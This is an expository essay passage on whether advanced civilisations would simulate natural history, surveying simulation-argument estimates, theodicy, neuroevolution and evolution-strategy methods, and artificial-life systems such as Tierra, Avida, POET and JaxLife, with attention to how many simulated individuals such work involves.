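Estimates of the chance of a ban are little more than guesses. Johnson lists five possible outcomes, including ethical objections, and gives each a probability of 20% because we have no information to separate them. A reader objected that the answer then depends on how the list is drawn up, which seems right. If "we destroy ourselves" were split into war and disease, the probability of ethical objections would drop to about 17%. Saad assumes that simulations with conscious minds become feasible, and then gives a 5% chance of a universally enforced human ban and a 75% chance that somebody runs such simulations on a large scale. He thinks they have a 60% chance of becoming feasible if technological progress continues, so the chance that they are both feasible and run on a large scale is about 45% in that case. This estimate covers simulations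 of societies for any purpose, so the figure for simulations of evolution should be lower.

Bostrom also suggests reasons unrelated to ethics for losing interest in ancestor simulations. They might have no scientific value to beings who already understood so much, and anyone who wanted pleasure could get it more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres.

An ancestor simulation needn't include much evolution. Bostrom writes in his abstract of civilizations simulating "their evolutionary history", but his estimate of the computing power required counts only human brains, about 100 billion of them. He expects the simulators to simulate the surroundings only in as much detail as the people inside could notice. They could start with humans already in place and add fossils without simulating the organisms that left them. So someone could fully accept Bostrom's argument and still think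 that simulations of natural history will be rare.

### What a world full of suffering says about its makers

Philosophers of religion have approached simulators' motives by asking who would make a world like ours. They start with the problem of natural evil: why would a good and all-powerful God allow suffering that nobody chose, such as that caused by disease, earthquakes and predators?

Dainton answers that God may not have made this world directly. If we live in a simulation, its programmers are to blame for its diseases, much as the designers of *Grand Theft Auto* are for the violence in that game. Natural evil would then result from somebody's free choice, which many theists already accept as an explanation for murder and war. In *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Johnson (2011) argues that theists who claim to know that God exists despite the evidence from suffering are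 committed to this view. *Omission Theodicy* (2025) rejects such "extravagant metaphysical speculations" and holds that it is enough that free creatures could have prevented the suffering.

Facal draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the suffering in our world is evidence that we aren't in a simulation. People have gradually extended moral concern to more kinds of beings, so a civilization advanced enough to simulate us would probably think that we mattered, and so would be unlikely to make a world with so much suffering. Saad, however, thinks that if somebody did create our universe, its moral flaws suggest that the creator was flawed or indifferent.

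Facal and Saad can both be right. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom puts the chance that we live in a simulation at around 20%. Suppose someone starts from that figure, before taking suffering into account, and thinks half of all simulators would prevent suffering. That person gives an 80% chance to an unsimulated world, 10% to a simulation whose simulators prevent suffering, and 10% to one whose simulators allow it. The suffering in our world rules out the second possibility. The chance of a simulation then falls from 20% to about 11%, as Facal would expect, and any simulators must be ones who allow suffering, as Saad would expect.

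A theist of the kind Dainton has in mind would also rule out the 80%, believing that God wouldn't have made an unsimulated world like this one. That leaves only the simulation by permissive makers, which is why Dainton can say that belief in God greatly strengthens the case for a simulation. Without that belief the argument is weak, because natural selection would produce suffering in an unsimulated world anyway.

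Makers might allow suffering without being callous. They might not realise that their creatures can feel, and Saad thinks there is a substantial chance of people unwittingly running conscious simulations. They might also have what they consider a good reason. Dainton argues that beings who aren't omniscient may be able to find out how a complex living world develops only by building it and watching. He wonders whether our world is an experiment to discover how a world like this could have less natural evil. If so, its makers caused a great deal of suffering because they wanted to learn how to prevent it.

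### Cheaper ways to get the answers

Dainton's claim that one has to build a world and watch it is true of the exact course of events, but most of the scientific questions here are about how often something happens. The pressure of a gas is easy to calculate without predicting the path of each molecule. It might also be possible to calculate how often intelligence evolves without simulating each world's history, although nobody has found the equivalent of the gas laws.

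Evolution on Earth has already repeated itself in some cases. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that it would probably evolve again, whereas human-level intelligence has appeared only once. Researchers can also replay evolution experimentally in bacteria, which have no nervous system. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, and only one of them has evolved the ability to live on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Telescopes could eventually show how many planets have atmospheres altered by life, which would be direct evidence about the early steps of the Great Filter, but they would provide much less evidence about whether a planet has animals or what its inhabitants value.

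Researchers can also use very simple models to answer questions about minds. Saad cites one by the economist Thomas Schelling in which agents moved house according to how many of their neighbours were like them. Even a slight preference for similar neighbours led to segregation. The agents were hardly more than markers on a grid, and giving them life histories and feelings would have added nothing to the result. Models like this might explain why most civilizations would value cooperation or fear outsiders, even if the simulated agents did neither.

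Saad thinks we shouldn't count on superintelligent AI to make research simulations unnecessary. Such an AI might arrive late or be too expensive for most researchers. It would also have limited computing power, so it would need approximations for problems it couldn't solve exactly, and simulations are often good approximations. But limited computing power also gives researchers a reason to make each simulated animal as simple as the question allows. These considerations make simulations likely without making sentient ones likely, and Saad expects most large social simulations to contain no conscious minds. He points out that simulations could even replace painful experiments on real animals, if the simulated animals felt nothing.

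Earth provides only one full history to check a simple model against. A careful group might therefore simulate a few dozen worlds in detail to test its simple model, then use that model for the other hundred thousand, which would avoid simulating nearly all the animals. But if the detailed worlds were as large as Earth and their animals were sentient, fifty of them would still contain fifty times the suffering of natural history.

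The amount of computation required may also matter less to a civilization with far more computing power than ours. If a detailed simulation uses only a tiny share of that power, somebody may run one to avoid having to work out what to leave out. Simpler models are also no use to people who want wild nature to exist, because a model can accurately predict the number of deer in a forest without creating any deer.

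## How evolutionary methods produce trained agents

Engineers already use evolution to produce capable agents. Their projects are evidence of how many individuals a practical application needs, how long each one runs, and what happens to those that do badly. Most of these individuals are neural networks, which turn inputs such as a picture of a game into outputs such as a joystick move. A network's behavior depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part influences another. Researchers call evolutionary search over the weights or structure of networks neuroevolution.

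Before 2025, most of this work used small networks and simple games. Since then, researchers have applied similar methods to large language models and to the programs those models write.

### Genetic algorithms and NEAT

The simplest method works much like the example with rows of switches. A program creates networks with random weights, tests each one on a task, and chooses the highest-scoring networks as parents. It makes each network in the next generation by copying a randomly chosen parent and adding a small random amount to each weight.

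Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used this method to produce players of Atari video games. Their networks had more than four million weights, which many researchers had thought too many for such a simple procedure. Each generation contained 1,000 new networks and one unaltered copy of the best so far. A network played one episode of at most 20,000 frames, or about five and a half minutes at the console's 60 frames a second. The 20 best then became parents, with about 50 offspring each. (The ten best also played 30 extra episodes, so that luck would be less likely to decide which one the program kept unaltered.)

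Only the single best network in each generation ran again unchanged. The other parents were replaced by altered copies of themselves, and the rest were discarded. Each network's weights stayed fixed while it played, so no individual network learned anything.

The results were about as good as the leading methods of the time. Evolution hardly mattered in Skiing and Venture, where the best of the first thousand random networks already beat a network that had trained by gradient descent for a week or more. Those games were probably easier than people had thought. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk was harder, and took about 1,500 generations of 12,500 networks each.

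The longer Atari runs lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations, depending on the game. Five runs on each of 13 games involved roughly 58 million networks and 200 years of play in total. A single run completed just over three years of play in about a day on one desktop computer.

A fitness function can reward something other than success. In a maze with dead ends near the goal, networks rewarded for getting closer to the goal got stuck. Such and colleagues solved the maze with novelty search, which rewards networks for ending up where few others have. Each generation had 20,000 new networks, and those that ended up in common locations were not selected.

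All these networks had a fixed structure. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, also evolves the wiring. It starts with simple networks, usually with the inputs connected directly to the outputs. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. NEAT numbers each structural addition so that it can match corresponding parts when it combines two parents.

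A new unit usually makes a network perform worse until later mutations make the unit useful. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and has them compete mainly within their own species, so that a promising structure has time to improve. The program still deletes the worst members of each species.

A later version, HyperNEAT, evolves a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) lists HyperNEAT's Atari scores alongside those of other methods. HyperNEAT scored 2,260 on Frostbite, against 180 for a gradient-trained network, but only 2.8 on Breakout, where the gradient-trained network scored 552.

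### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy keeps one central network instead of a lasting population. At each step, the program makes many slightly altered copies, scores them, and moves the central network in the direction that the scores favour. The version that Salimans and his co-authors at OpenAI used has this update formula:

**θ ← θ + α × (1 / nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ**

Here θ is the list of weights, n the number of copies, εᵢ the random direction in which copy i differs from the centre, σ the size of the change, Fᵢ copy i's score, and α a number that controls how far the centre moves.

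Suppose a network has only two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and the program tries four copies with σ = 0.1. (A real strategy draws the directions at random from a bell curve.)

| Direction εᵢ | Weights tried | Score Fᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 0.6, −0.1 | 14 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.4, −0.3 | 10 |
| (+1, −1) | 0.6, −0.3 | 15 |
| (−1, +1) | 0.4, −0.1 | 9 |

For the first weight, the sum is 14 − 10 + 15 − 9 = 10. For the second, it is 14 − 10 − 15 + 9 = −2. Dividing both by nσ, which is 0.4, gives 25 and −5. If α is 0.002, the first weight rises by 0.05 to 0.55 and the second falls by 0.01 to −0.21.

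The program then deletes all four copies, including the one that scored 15, so no copy survives by doing well, even though the method is named after evolution. The copy that scored 9 affected the result as much as the one that scored 15, because it was as far below the average as the other was above it.

Salimans and colleagues took ten minutes to teach a simulated humanoid to walk, using 1,440 processor cores. Their method beat A3C, a leading gradient-based method, on 23 Atari games and lost on 28. Later papers report different numbers of copies per update. One by Such and colleagues gives 10,000, while a 2025 paper on language models gives a maximum of 1,440, which is also the number of cores. The humanoid needed about 100 updates, so the total was roughly between 144,000 and a million copies.

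### Population-based training

In population-based training, the individuals learn during their lives. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained 10 to 80 game-playing agents at once, each by gradient descent. Evolution acted mainly on the settings that control training, such as the learning rate, which determines how much an agent changes after each experience.

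Each agent trains for one to ten million steps in its game before the program compares it with the others. In one version, the program replaces the weights and settings of an agent in the bottom 20% with those of a random agent from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008, and training continues.

A population of 40 agents reached 106% of human performance on a set of three-dimensional games, while 40 agents that trained with random settings and no copying reached 93%. The gain on the strategy game StarCraft II was smaller, from 36% to 39%. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of 20 to 40 were usually enough and that larger ones brought diminishing returns.

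The losing agent's computer process keeps running, but with another agent's weights, so everything the losing agent had learned is gone. This might be the closest thing to death in any of these methods, since the agent could have had millions of steps of experience. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), a follow-up meant to fix how losers are chosen, describes the original process as greedy because it favors short-term gains, which can hurt performance later in training. Good schedules often keep the learning rate high for a long time, whereas the original method tends to lower it early for a quick gain. Some overwritten agents might therefore have ended up among the best if they had kept training.

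### POET

The methods described so far need a person to choose the task. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that evolves tasks together with the agents that attempt them, and tests it on a two-legged walker that had to cross obstacle courses.

POET starts with flat ground and one random network, and then repeats three operations:

1. It alters existing courses by changing features such as the width of gaps or the height of stumps. It accepts a new course only if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy.
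2. It improves the agent on each course with an evolution strategy, using 512 altered copies per update.
3. It tries agents from other courses, and replaces the resident agent if one of them does better.

POET kept at most 20 courses at a time. To make room for a new one, it removed the oldest, however well the agent there was doing.

Without transferring agents between courses, POET solved none of the hardest ones. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing agent back to the flat course, where it walked faster and used less energy than the original. About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts in each run succeeded.

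An evolution strategy on its own also failed on courses that POET had invented and solved. It scored at most 40 on three of them, where 230 counted as success. Its walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling and none for standing still.

Each full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and up to 25,200 rounds. With 20 courses and 512 copies for each, that comes to as many as 258 million networks. Each network lasted for one attempt of at most 2,000 steps, or fewer if it fell over.

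### Language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that evolution strategies can handle networks with billions of weights, which researchers had long assumed was impossible. They tuned seven existing language models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, to solve arithmetic puzzles such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, and needed only 30 altered copies of a model per update. After 500 updates, accuracy had risen by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, a standard gradient-based method that reinforces the better answers in a group.

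Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, went to the other extreme, with up to 1,048,576 copies per update. They made this practical by altering the weights in a very restricted pattern. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the simplest pattern needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Because the copies can also share most of their calculations, it is unclear whether to count them as a million individuals or as a single network running with a million small variations.

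The largest population trained a small language model from scratch, with each copy reading 100 characters per update. The model predicted text slightly better than a comparable gradient-trained model that had seen the same amount of data per step, but training it took about 180 times as much processor time. The method did better at tuning. With the same hardware and time, it brought one model to 35% on arithmetic puzzles, compared with 23% for GRPO.

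In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tuned the same model on four tasks with an evolution strategy and with GRPO. Given enough updates, the evolution strategy was more accurate on all four. But it changed the weights about 90 to 100 times as much as GRPO did, and most of the change was random drift that did not help with the task. After training on the four tasks in turn, the model tuned with the evolution strategy had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on a test of general knowledge, while the one tuned with GRPO had improved slightly. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of problem.

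Researchers are also trying to use fewer copies. Sarkar et al.'s original method tests each random direction twice, once forwards and once backwards. The version in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) tests each direction only once. In 14 comparisons with equal training time, on models of up to 14 billion weights, it did significantly better in 11 and never significantly worse.

### Evolving programs and coding agents

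In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, the individuals are computer programs. A user describes a problem and supplies a simple program that attempts it and a way to score the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model then "mutates" some of the better programs, and an evaluator acts as the fitness function. The language model can use programming knowledge from its training, so these mutations aren't random.

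AlphaEvolve adds a new program to its database only if the program works correctly and ranks highly, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve can keep separate subpopulations or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

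AlphaEvolve has improved on the best known solutions to many problems. It still needs a lot of human guidance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve belongs to Google, but the approach also works with other companies' models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that also works well with openly available models, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

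*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. The system picks agents from an archive and has them modify their own code. It adds the new agents to the archive if they still work and discards the rest. An archived agent isn't running, but the system can use it as a parent much later, even if its descendants perform better.

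Newer systems change how selection works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys, rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, so an agent that scores poorly itself can still be a valuable parent. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't alter its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces modifications.

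### How many individuals, and for how long

The table gives approximate totals for a single run, or for a single update where the number of updates is unknown.

| Run | Individuals | How long each is active | What happens to the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, one Atari game (Such and colleagues) | 348,000 to 1.8 million | Usually one episode, up to 20,000 frames | Never run again |
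| Genetic algorithm, walking humanoid (Such and colleagues) | 19 million | Five episodes | Never run again |
| Evolution strategy, walking humanoid (Salimans and colleagues) | 144,000 to 1 million | One episode | Deleted after their scores shift the centre |
| Population-based training, 3D games (Jaderberg and colleagues) | 40 at a time | At least 1 million steps between comparisons | Overwritten |
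| POET (Wang and colleagues) | Up to 258 million | One attempt, up to 2,000 steps | Deleted after their scores shift the centre |
| Tuning a language model (Qiu and colleagues) | 15,000 | One set of puzzles | Deleted after their scores shift the centre |
| Training a small language model (Sarkar and colleagues) | 1 million per update | 100 characters per update | Deleted after their scores shift the centre |

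The number of individuals in a run is a poor guide to their total experience. Forty agents that each train for a million steps have 40 million steps of experience in total, as much as 20,000 of POET's walkers that each use their full allotted time. It would make sense for N in the formula for expected suffering to count time as well as individuals. Whether any of these individuals matters morally is a separate question.

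### Could evolution produce general intelligence?

Wang and colleagues argue that an algorithm that keeps inventing its own problems could lead to general intelligence, because natural evolution is the only process that has ever produced intelligence at the human level. They think the route from today's systems may involve too many intermediate skills for anyone to plan, and that such an algorithm might find the route without a plan. Jeff Clune, a senior co-author of the POET paper, has proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would search for network designs, learning methods and training environments together. The philosopher David Chalmers also drew on natural evolution in 2010, arguing that if a mindless process produced human intelligence, people should be able to produce it too, and that artificial evolution is one way they might do so.

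Life on Earth shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but that process had billions of years and an entire planet. It doesn't show that evolution is a practical way to produce intelligence with far less time and fewer resources.

Gradient descent usually needs much less computation than an evolution strategy. In the example with two weights, the evolution strategy needed four copies to find that the score was changing at rates of 25 and −5. Gradient descent can calculate both rates from one copy by working backwards through the network to find how each weight affected the result. The difference is far greater with billions of weights, where 30 random copies give only a rough idea of the right direction. This imprecision is why so much of the change that Hoy and colleagues measured was drift.

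Today's strongest models are trained by gradient descent. Even the successes of evolution mostly depend on it, since Qiu and colleagues started with language models already trained by gradient descent, and AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine use such models to propose changes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies may still be necessary for superintelligence, because they need only a score for the final result and no human guidance along the way. But GRPO can also learn from final results alone, so this isn't much of an advantage.

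A better reply is that language models learned from human writing. Wang and his co-authors claimed that no amount of coevolution on a fixed task would produce an AI that could write poetry. Language models can write poetry, and most of their training was on a fixed task, predicting text. But people wrote that text, so the models started from the products of natural evolution and human culture. Their success doesn't show that gradient descent could produce intelligence without those products. This hardly matters to an engineer, because the text already exists.

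### What is left of the engineering motive

On the assumptions in the previous section, a developer would need about 3,000 simulated worlds to be fairly sure of getting one intelligent species. This is a very unattractive way to build a capable agent compared with gradient descent. A developer would use it only if they had run out of better options, or had so much computing power that the amount used no longer mattered.

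Smaller-scale evolutionary methods will probably remain in use. They work when a system contains steps that gradient descent can't handle, and they can use spare computing power when data is scarce. Open-ended systems may also find solutions nobody would have thought to aim for. But none of this requires an artificial ecosystem with hunger or predators, and developers have a financial reason to test fewer individuals and stop each test early.

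Gradient training doesn't use a population of competing individuals, but it doesn't necessarily involve less activity. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to give shorter answers, the evolution strategy used one answer from each of 30 altered models, while GRPO used 30 answers from the same model. If producing an answer involved any experience, both methods would involve about the same amount, though GRPO had no losing models to delete.

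The strongest reason to simulate natural history in full is therefore scientific. A biologist who wants to know how often evolution produces intelligence can't replace evolution with gradient descent, whereas an engineer can use any method that produces a good agent.

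## How artificial ecosystems work

The ten thousand virtual planets are hypothetical, but biologists have long wanted something like them. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) described the ideal experiment as creating many planetary systems, some almost identical and others differing in one respect, and observing them for billions of years. He settled for breeding small programs in a computer's memory. His system, Tierra, was an early landmark in artificial life, the field that studies life by building living or lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry.

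Researchers have since built many such worlds. They differ in what an organism is made of, what it has to obtain, and how it reproduces and dies.

### Tierra

A Tierra organism is a short program that copies itself, with memory as its living space and processor time as its food. Ray wrote the first one by hand, in 80 instructions, and put it in a "soup" of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. To reproduce, the program finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves an empty block of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. This takes a little over 800 steps. The copy then gets its own turns on the processor.

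About 375 organisms fill 80% of the soup, at which point a routine called the reaper starts killing them. New programs join the bottom of its queue, and the program at the top dies. Errors can move a program up the queue, so faulty programs tend to die sooner, but the risk of death rises with age for all. A dead program gets no more processor time, but its instructions stay in the soup until another program reuses the space.

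Ray designed the ancestor only to copy itself, but parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Tierra stops programs from writing over one another, but lets them run one another's code. In one case, a single flipped bit turned a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the part that does the copying. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but they can use the copying code of a complete program nearby. This host program loses nothing directly, although it now has a competitor.

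Some hosts evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran such a program's copying code, the program took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself.

### One life in Avida

Avida, a later system, has a simpler kind of death. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) ran Avida on a grid of 3,600 cells with one program in each. When a program finishes copying itself, the copy goes into the parent's cell or one of the eight around it, chosen at random, and replaces whatever was there.

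Programs get processor time in proportion to their length, and they can multiply their share by performing logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Given the shorter strings 1100 and 1010, for example, the function NAND gives 0111, with a 0 only where both inputs are 1. EQU, short for "equals", gives 1001, with a 1 wherever the inputs match. NAND doubles a program's share, while EQU, the hardest of the nine rewarded functions, multiplies it by 32. These multipliers compound, so a program that performs all nine functions gets more than 33 million times the share of an equally long program that performs none.

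One organism in an early population, for example, is 50 instructions long, like the ancestor. It inherits several harmless mutations, and a copying error at its birth adds the last change it needs to perform NAND. Its birth deletes the organism that previously occupied its cell.

At first, an Avida organism can execute about 30 instructions per update, Avida's unit of time, the same as its neighbours. Making a copy takes the ancestor 189 instructions, or 6.3 updates. If the organism outputs a correct NAND by the end of its first update, its speed doubles to about 60 instructions per update, so it finishes the remaining 159 instructions in another 2.65 updates and divides after 3.65 updates in total.

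It may not last that long, because each division turns one organism into two and the grid holds at most 3,600. If all organisms are equally fast, about half are replaced by new ones before they have made a copy. The faster organism has roughly a two-in-three chance of reaching its first division.

Death in Avida is almost entirely a matter of luck, and selection works through how fast organisms copy themselves. Suppose a program that can perform NAND makes three copies of itself. About four in five copies contain no errors, so most of its offspring can perform NAND too. Then a neighbour's offspring lands in the program's cell and replaces it. The program hadn't run out of energy or made a mistake, and the neighbour may well have been slower at copying itself.

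### How Avida evolved its hardest function

Lenski and colleagues tested whether random mutation and selection could build something as complicated as EQU. They started 50 populations, each with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but perform no logic operations. Each run was long enough for 15,873 generations at the ancestor's pace, or up to 57 million copies. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

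The lineages that evolved EQU took between 51 and 721 changes to do so. In the run that the researchers studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th change, in a program of 60 instructions, 35 of which were needed for EQU. The change just before had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that damaged genome. But when the researchers reversed that change in the program that could perform EQU, it lost the ability, so the harmful mutation had been a necessary step.

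In the control condition, the reward for EQU stayed the same, but there was no reward for the eight simpler functions. None of the 50 populations evolved EQU, even though they tried more genotypes on average than the others (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Their programs tended to become shorter and copy themselves faster instead. When the reward was removed for only one or two simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations (34%) evolved EQU, compared with 46% in the original runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

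Judging by the control, a simulation that rewards only intelligence is unlikely to produce it. It apparently has to reward simpler abilities first. But no particular simpler function was essential, so the early rewards needn't be for the same things that animals on Earth had to do.

### Creatures that eat, and creatures that don't

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) described a simulated world whose creatures, unlike Avida's organisms, can see and move. PolyWorld is a flat surface on which food grows. Each creature is a simple shape with a neural network, whose input is a small picture of the world from the creature's position. Certain neurons trigger fixed behaviours, including moving, turning, eating, mating and fighting.

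Every action and all activity in the network use energy. Creatures regain energy by eating food that grows. Dead creatures also turn into food, so creatures can live by killing one another. Two creatures reproduce if they overlap while both are trying to mate. Their offspring inherits a mixture of their genes, which set its size, strength, top speed and lifespan as well as the layout of its network. The network changes during the creature's life through Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

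Yaeger's larger runs had just over 300 creatures, which lived about 500 time steps on average. Early populations were often too inept to survive unaided. The program then maintained the population by adding random creatures or breeding from the most successful ones so far, until births could keep up with deaths, which never happened in some runs.

An artificial ecosystem can work without starvation or fighting. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) introduced Chromaria, where colourful creatures start at the centre of the world and look for a place to "plant" themselves. Each creature gets one attempt, and reproduces if the colours there are similar enough to its own. At first, the only matching colours are at the world's bright borders. Each creature that succeeds adds its colours to the landscape, which gives later creatures new places to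 plant.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, call a requirement that creatures must meet to reproduce a minimal criterion. They note that life on Earth must survive long enough to make a copy of itself, and that this is only one of a vast range of possible criteria. In Chromaria, a creature that fails to meet the criterion leaves no offspring, so selection does not require predators.

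### Newer worlds

Graphics processors have made larger worlds practical. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that gather energy from the ground, need more of it as they age, and make altered copies of themselves once they have saved enough. The agents can also program robots to help them. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents made diagonal stripes of fertile ground and travelled along them until the pattern collapsed. With 256 agents, their energy use went through peaks and then fell sharply as their main food source ran out.

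Lu and colleagues left chemistry, body shape and muscle control out of JaxLife because they assume advanced reasoning can evolve without them. They accept that a complete physical simulation of Earth over billions of years could produce beings as capable as people, but consider it computationally infeasible.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated much larger populations, reaching more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million cells. Their agents need water, energy and "biomass", the material for making offspring. They can kill one another, and agents with vision killed their target in about three-quarters of their attacks.

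In one run on a beach, agents without a sense of direction wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back to the water and died. Their biomass stayed on land, so the sea could support fewer and fewer agents, and the last one died after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run where the agents had a compass, some evolved to go ashore, eat the biomass their dead ancestors had left there and return to the water. This population lasted the full two million steps.

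The table compares the sizes of these worlds.

| World | Organisms alive at once | What controls each one | How an organism dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | About 375 at first | 80 instructions at first | It reaches the top of the reaper's queue |
| Avida | 3,600 | 50 instructions at first | A new organism takes its cell |
| PolyWorld | Just over 300 | Up to about 200 neurons | Starvation, fighting or old age |
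| JaxLife | Up to 256 | A neural network with memory | It runs out of energy |
| The world of Bejjani and colleagues | Over 60,000 | A network of 10,000 to 25,000 weights, without memory | Thirst, hunger, attack or old age |

Sixty thousand of the largest networks in the last row would have 1.5 billion weights in total, about as many as one small language model.

Other researchers search for promising worlds instead of building one. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), Kumar, Lu and colleagues at Sakana AI, MIT and elsewhere used an AI model that matches images with text to search cellular automata, which are grids whose cells turn on or off depending on their neighbours. For each of 262,144 possible sets of rules, they compared pictures of the grid with the most similar earlier picture, and gave high scores to worlds that kept looking different. Conway's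 Game of Life, the most famous of these worlds, ranked in the top 5%.

The patterns in these grids are far simpler than PolyWorld's creatures, but Kumar and colleagues hope the method will one day find worlds that develop from simple cells into "an artificial alien civilization". Such a search would presumably run a great many worlds and reject nearly all of them, including some where animals had evolved.

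*OpenLife* (2026) starts with far more capable organisms, language-model agents that have lasting memories and limits modelled on metabolism. The acknowledgements thank seven of these agents by name. Most artificial organisms are much less sophisticated, but Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that some could eventually deserve moral consideration.

### Why the novelty runs out

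Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex forms without settling on a final solution. Chan (2023), in *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, calls open-endedness one of the grand challenges of the field. Artificial worlds usually produce a burst of surprising forms and then little that is new. In Tierra's long runs, programs around 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs 400 to 800 instructions long then took over within another one or two million executed instructions, and nothing substantially larger replaced them.

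One likely reason is that the programs run out of problems to solve. An Avida program that performs all nine functions has no others to discover, so it can improve only by copying itself more efficiently. Selection can also favor simplicity over complexity, as it did for Tierra's parasites and for the Avida populations that could earn a reward only for EQU.

Copying errors also limit how long programs can grow. Tierra's higher mutation rate flips one bit per 1,000 instructions copied. At that rate, about one in twelve copies of an 80-instruction program contains an error, and copies of a 1,400-instruction program average more than one error each. Two of Ray's communities died out after their programs grew towards this size, and the last survivors in one of them produced only sterile offspring.

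Researchers disagree about what artificial worlds need for open-ended evolution. Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions: organisms must meet a demanding minimal criterion to reproduce, new organisms must create new ways to meet it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their size and complexity must have no upper limit. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) argues that fission, fusion and cooperation are needed in addition to variation, heredity and selection. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as new. Lu and colleagues mention that an earlier world, Geb, reportedly passed a statistical test for open-ended evolution, but they describe it as relatively simple.

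### Bigger worlds, richer worlds and learning

A larger population can explore more variants and is less likely to die out by chance. Bejjani and colleagues tested this with four runs at each of five sizes. Agents with a compass evolved the trips ashore in every run that started with at least 2,048 agents. Smaller populations did so less reliably and were more likely to go extinct. If population size limits evolution, researchers have a reason to increase N, the number of organisms in the formula for expected suffering, whenever hardware improves.

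Other researchers want richer worlds. In *Microcosmos*, Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of progress to worlds that are too small and physics that isn't realistic enough. Their organisms are flexible threads of particles that swim through a simulated fluid, and one graphics processor can simulate up to 500,000 of these particles. Nothing is born or dies in Microcosmos yet, but the researchers expect to need births and deaths, and they hope to do very large runs later. More physics doesn't by itself make an organism more likely to feel anything, but it gives bodies more ways to malfunction and nervous systems more to monitor.

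Another remedy, which takes fewer resources, is to change how selection works. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) ranks artificial lifeforms on several goals at once so that no single type takes over. This produced a diverse population, though it isn't clear whether the variety would continue indefinitely.

Learning within a lifetime may matter most for sentience. It lets an organism try new behaviour without waiting for a mutation, and that behaviour changes the conditions its neighbours face. PolyWorld had a simple form of such learning in 1994, whereas JaxLife's agents have memory but keep the same weights for life. Bejjani and colleagues left out memory, partly to keep the networks small, so there is a trade-off between the number of organisms and their complexity. Lu and colleagues suggest evolving the reward function from which agents learn.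 Such agents would inherit a standard for which outcomes to seek or avoid, and this would be closer to valence than anything in Avida, whether or not they felt it.

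## How many lives and how much computation it would take to repeat evolution

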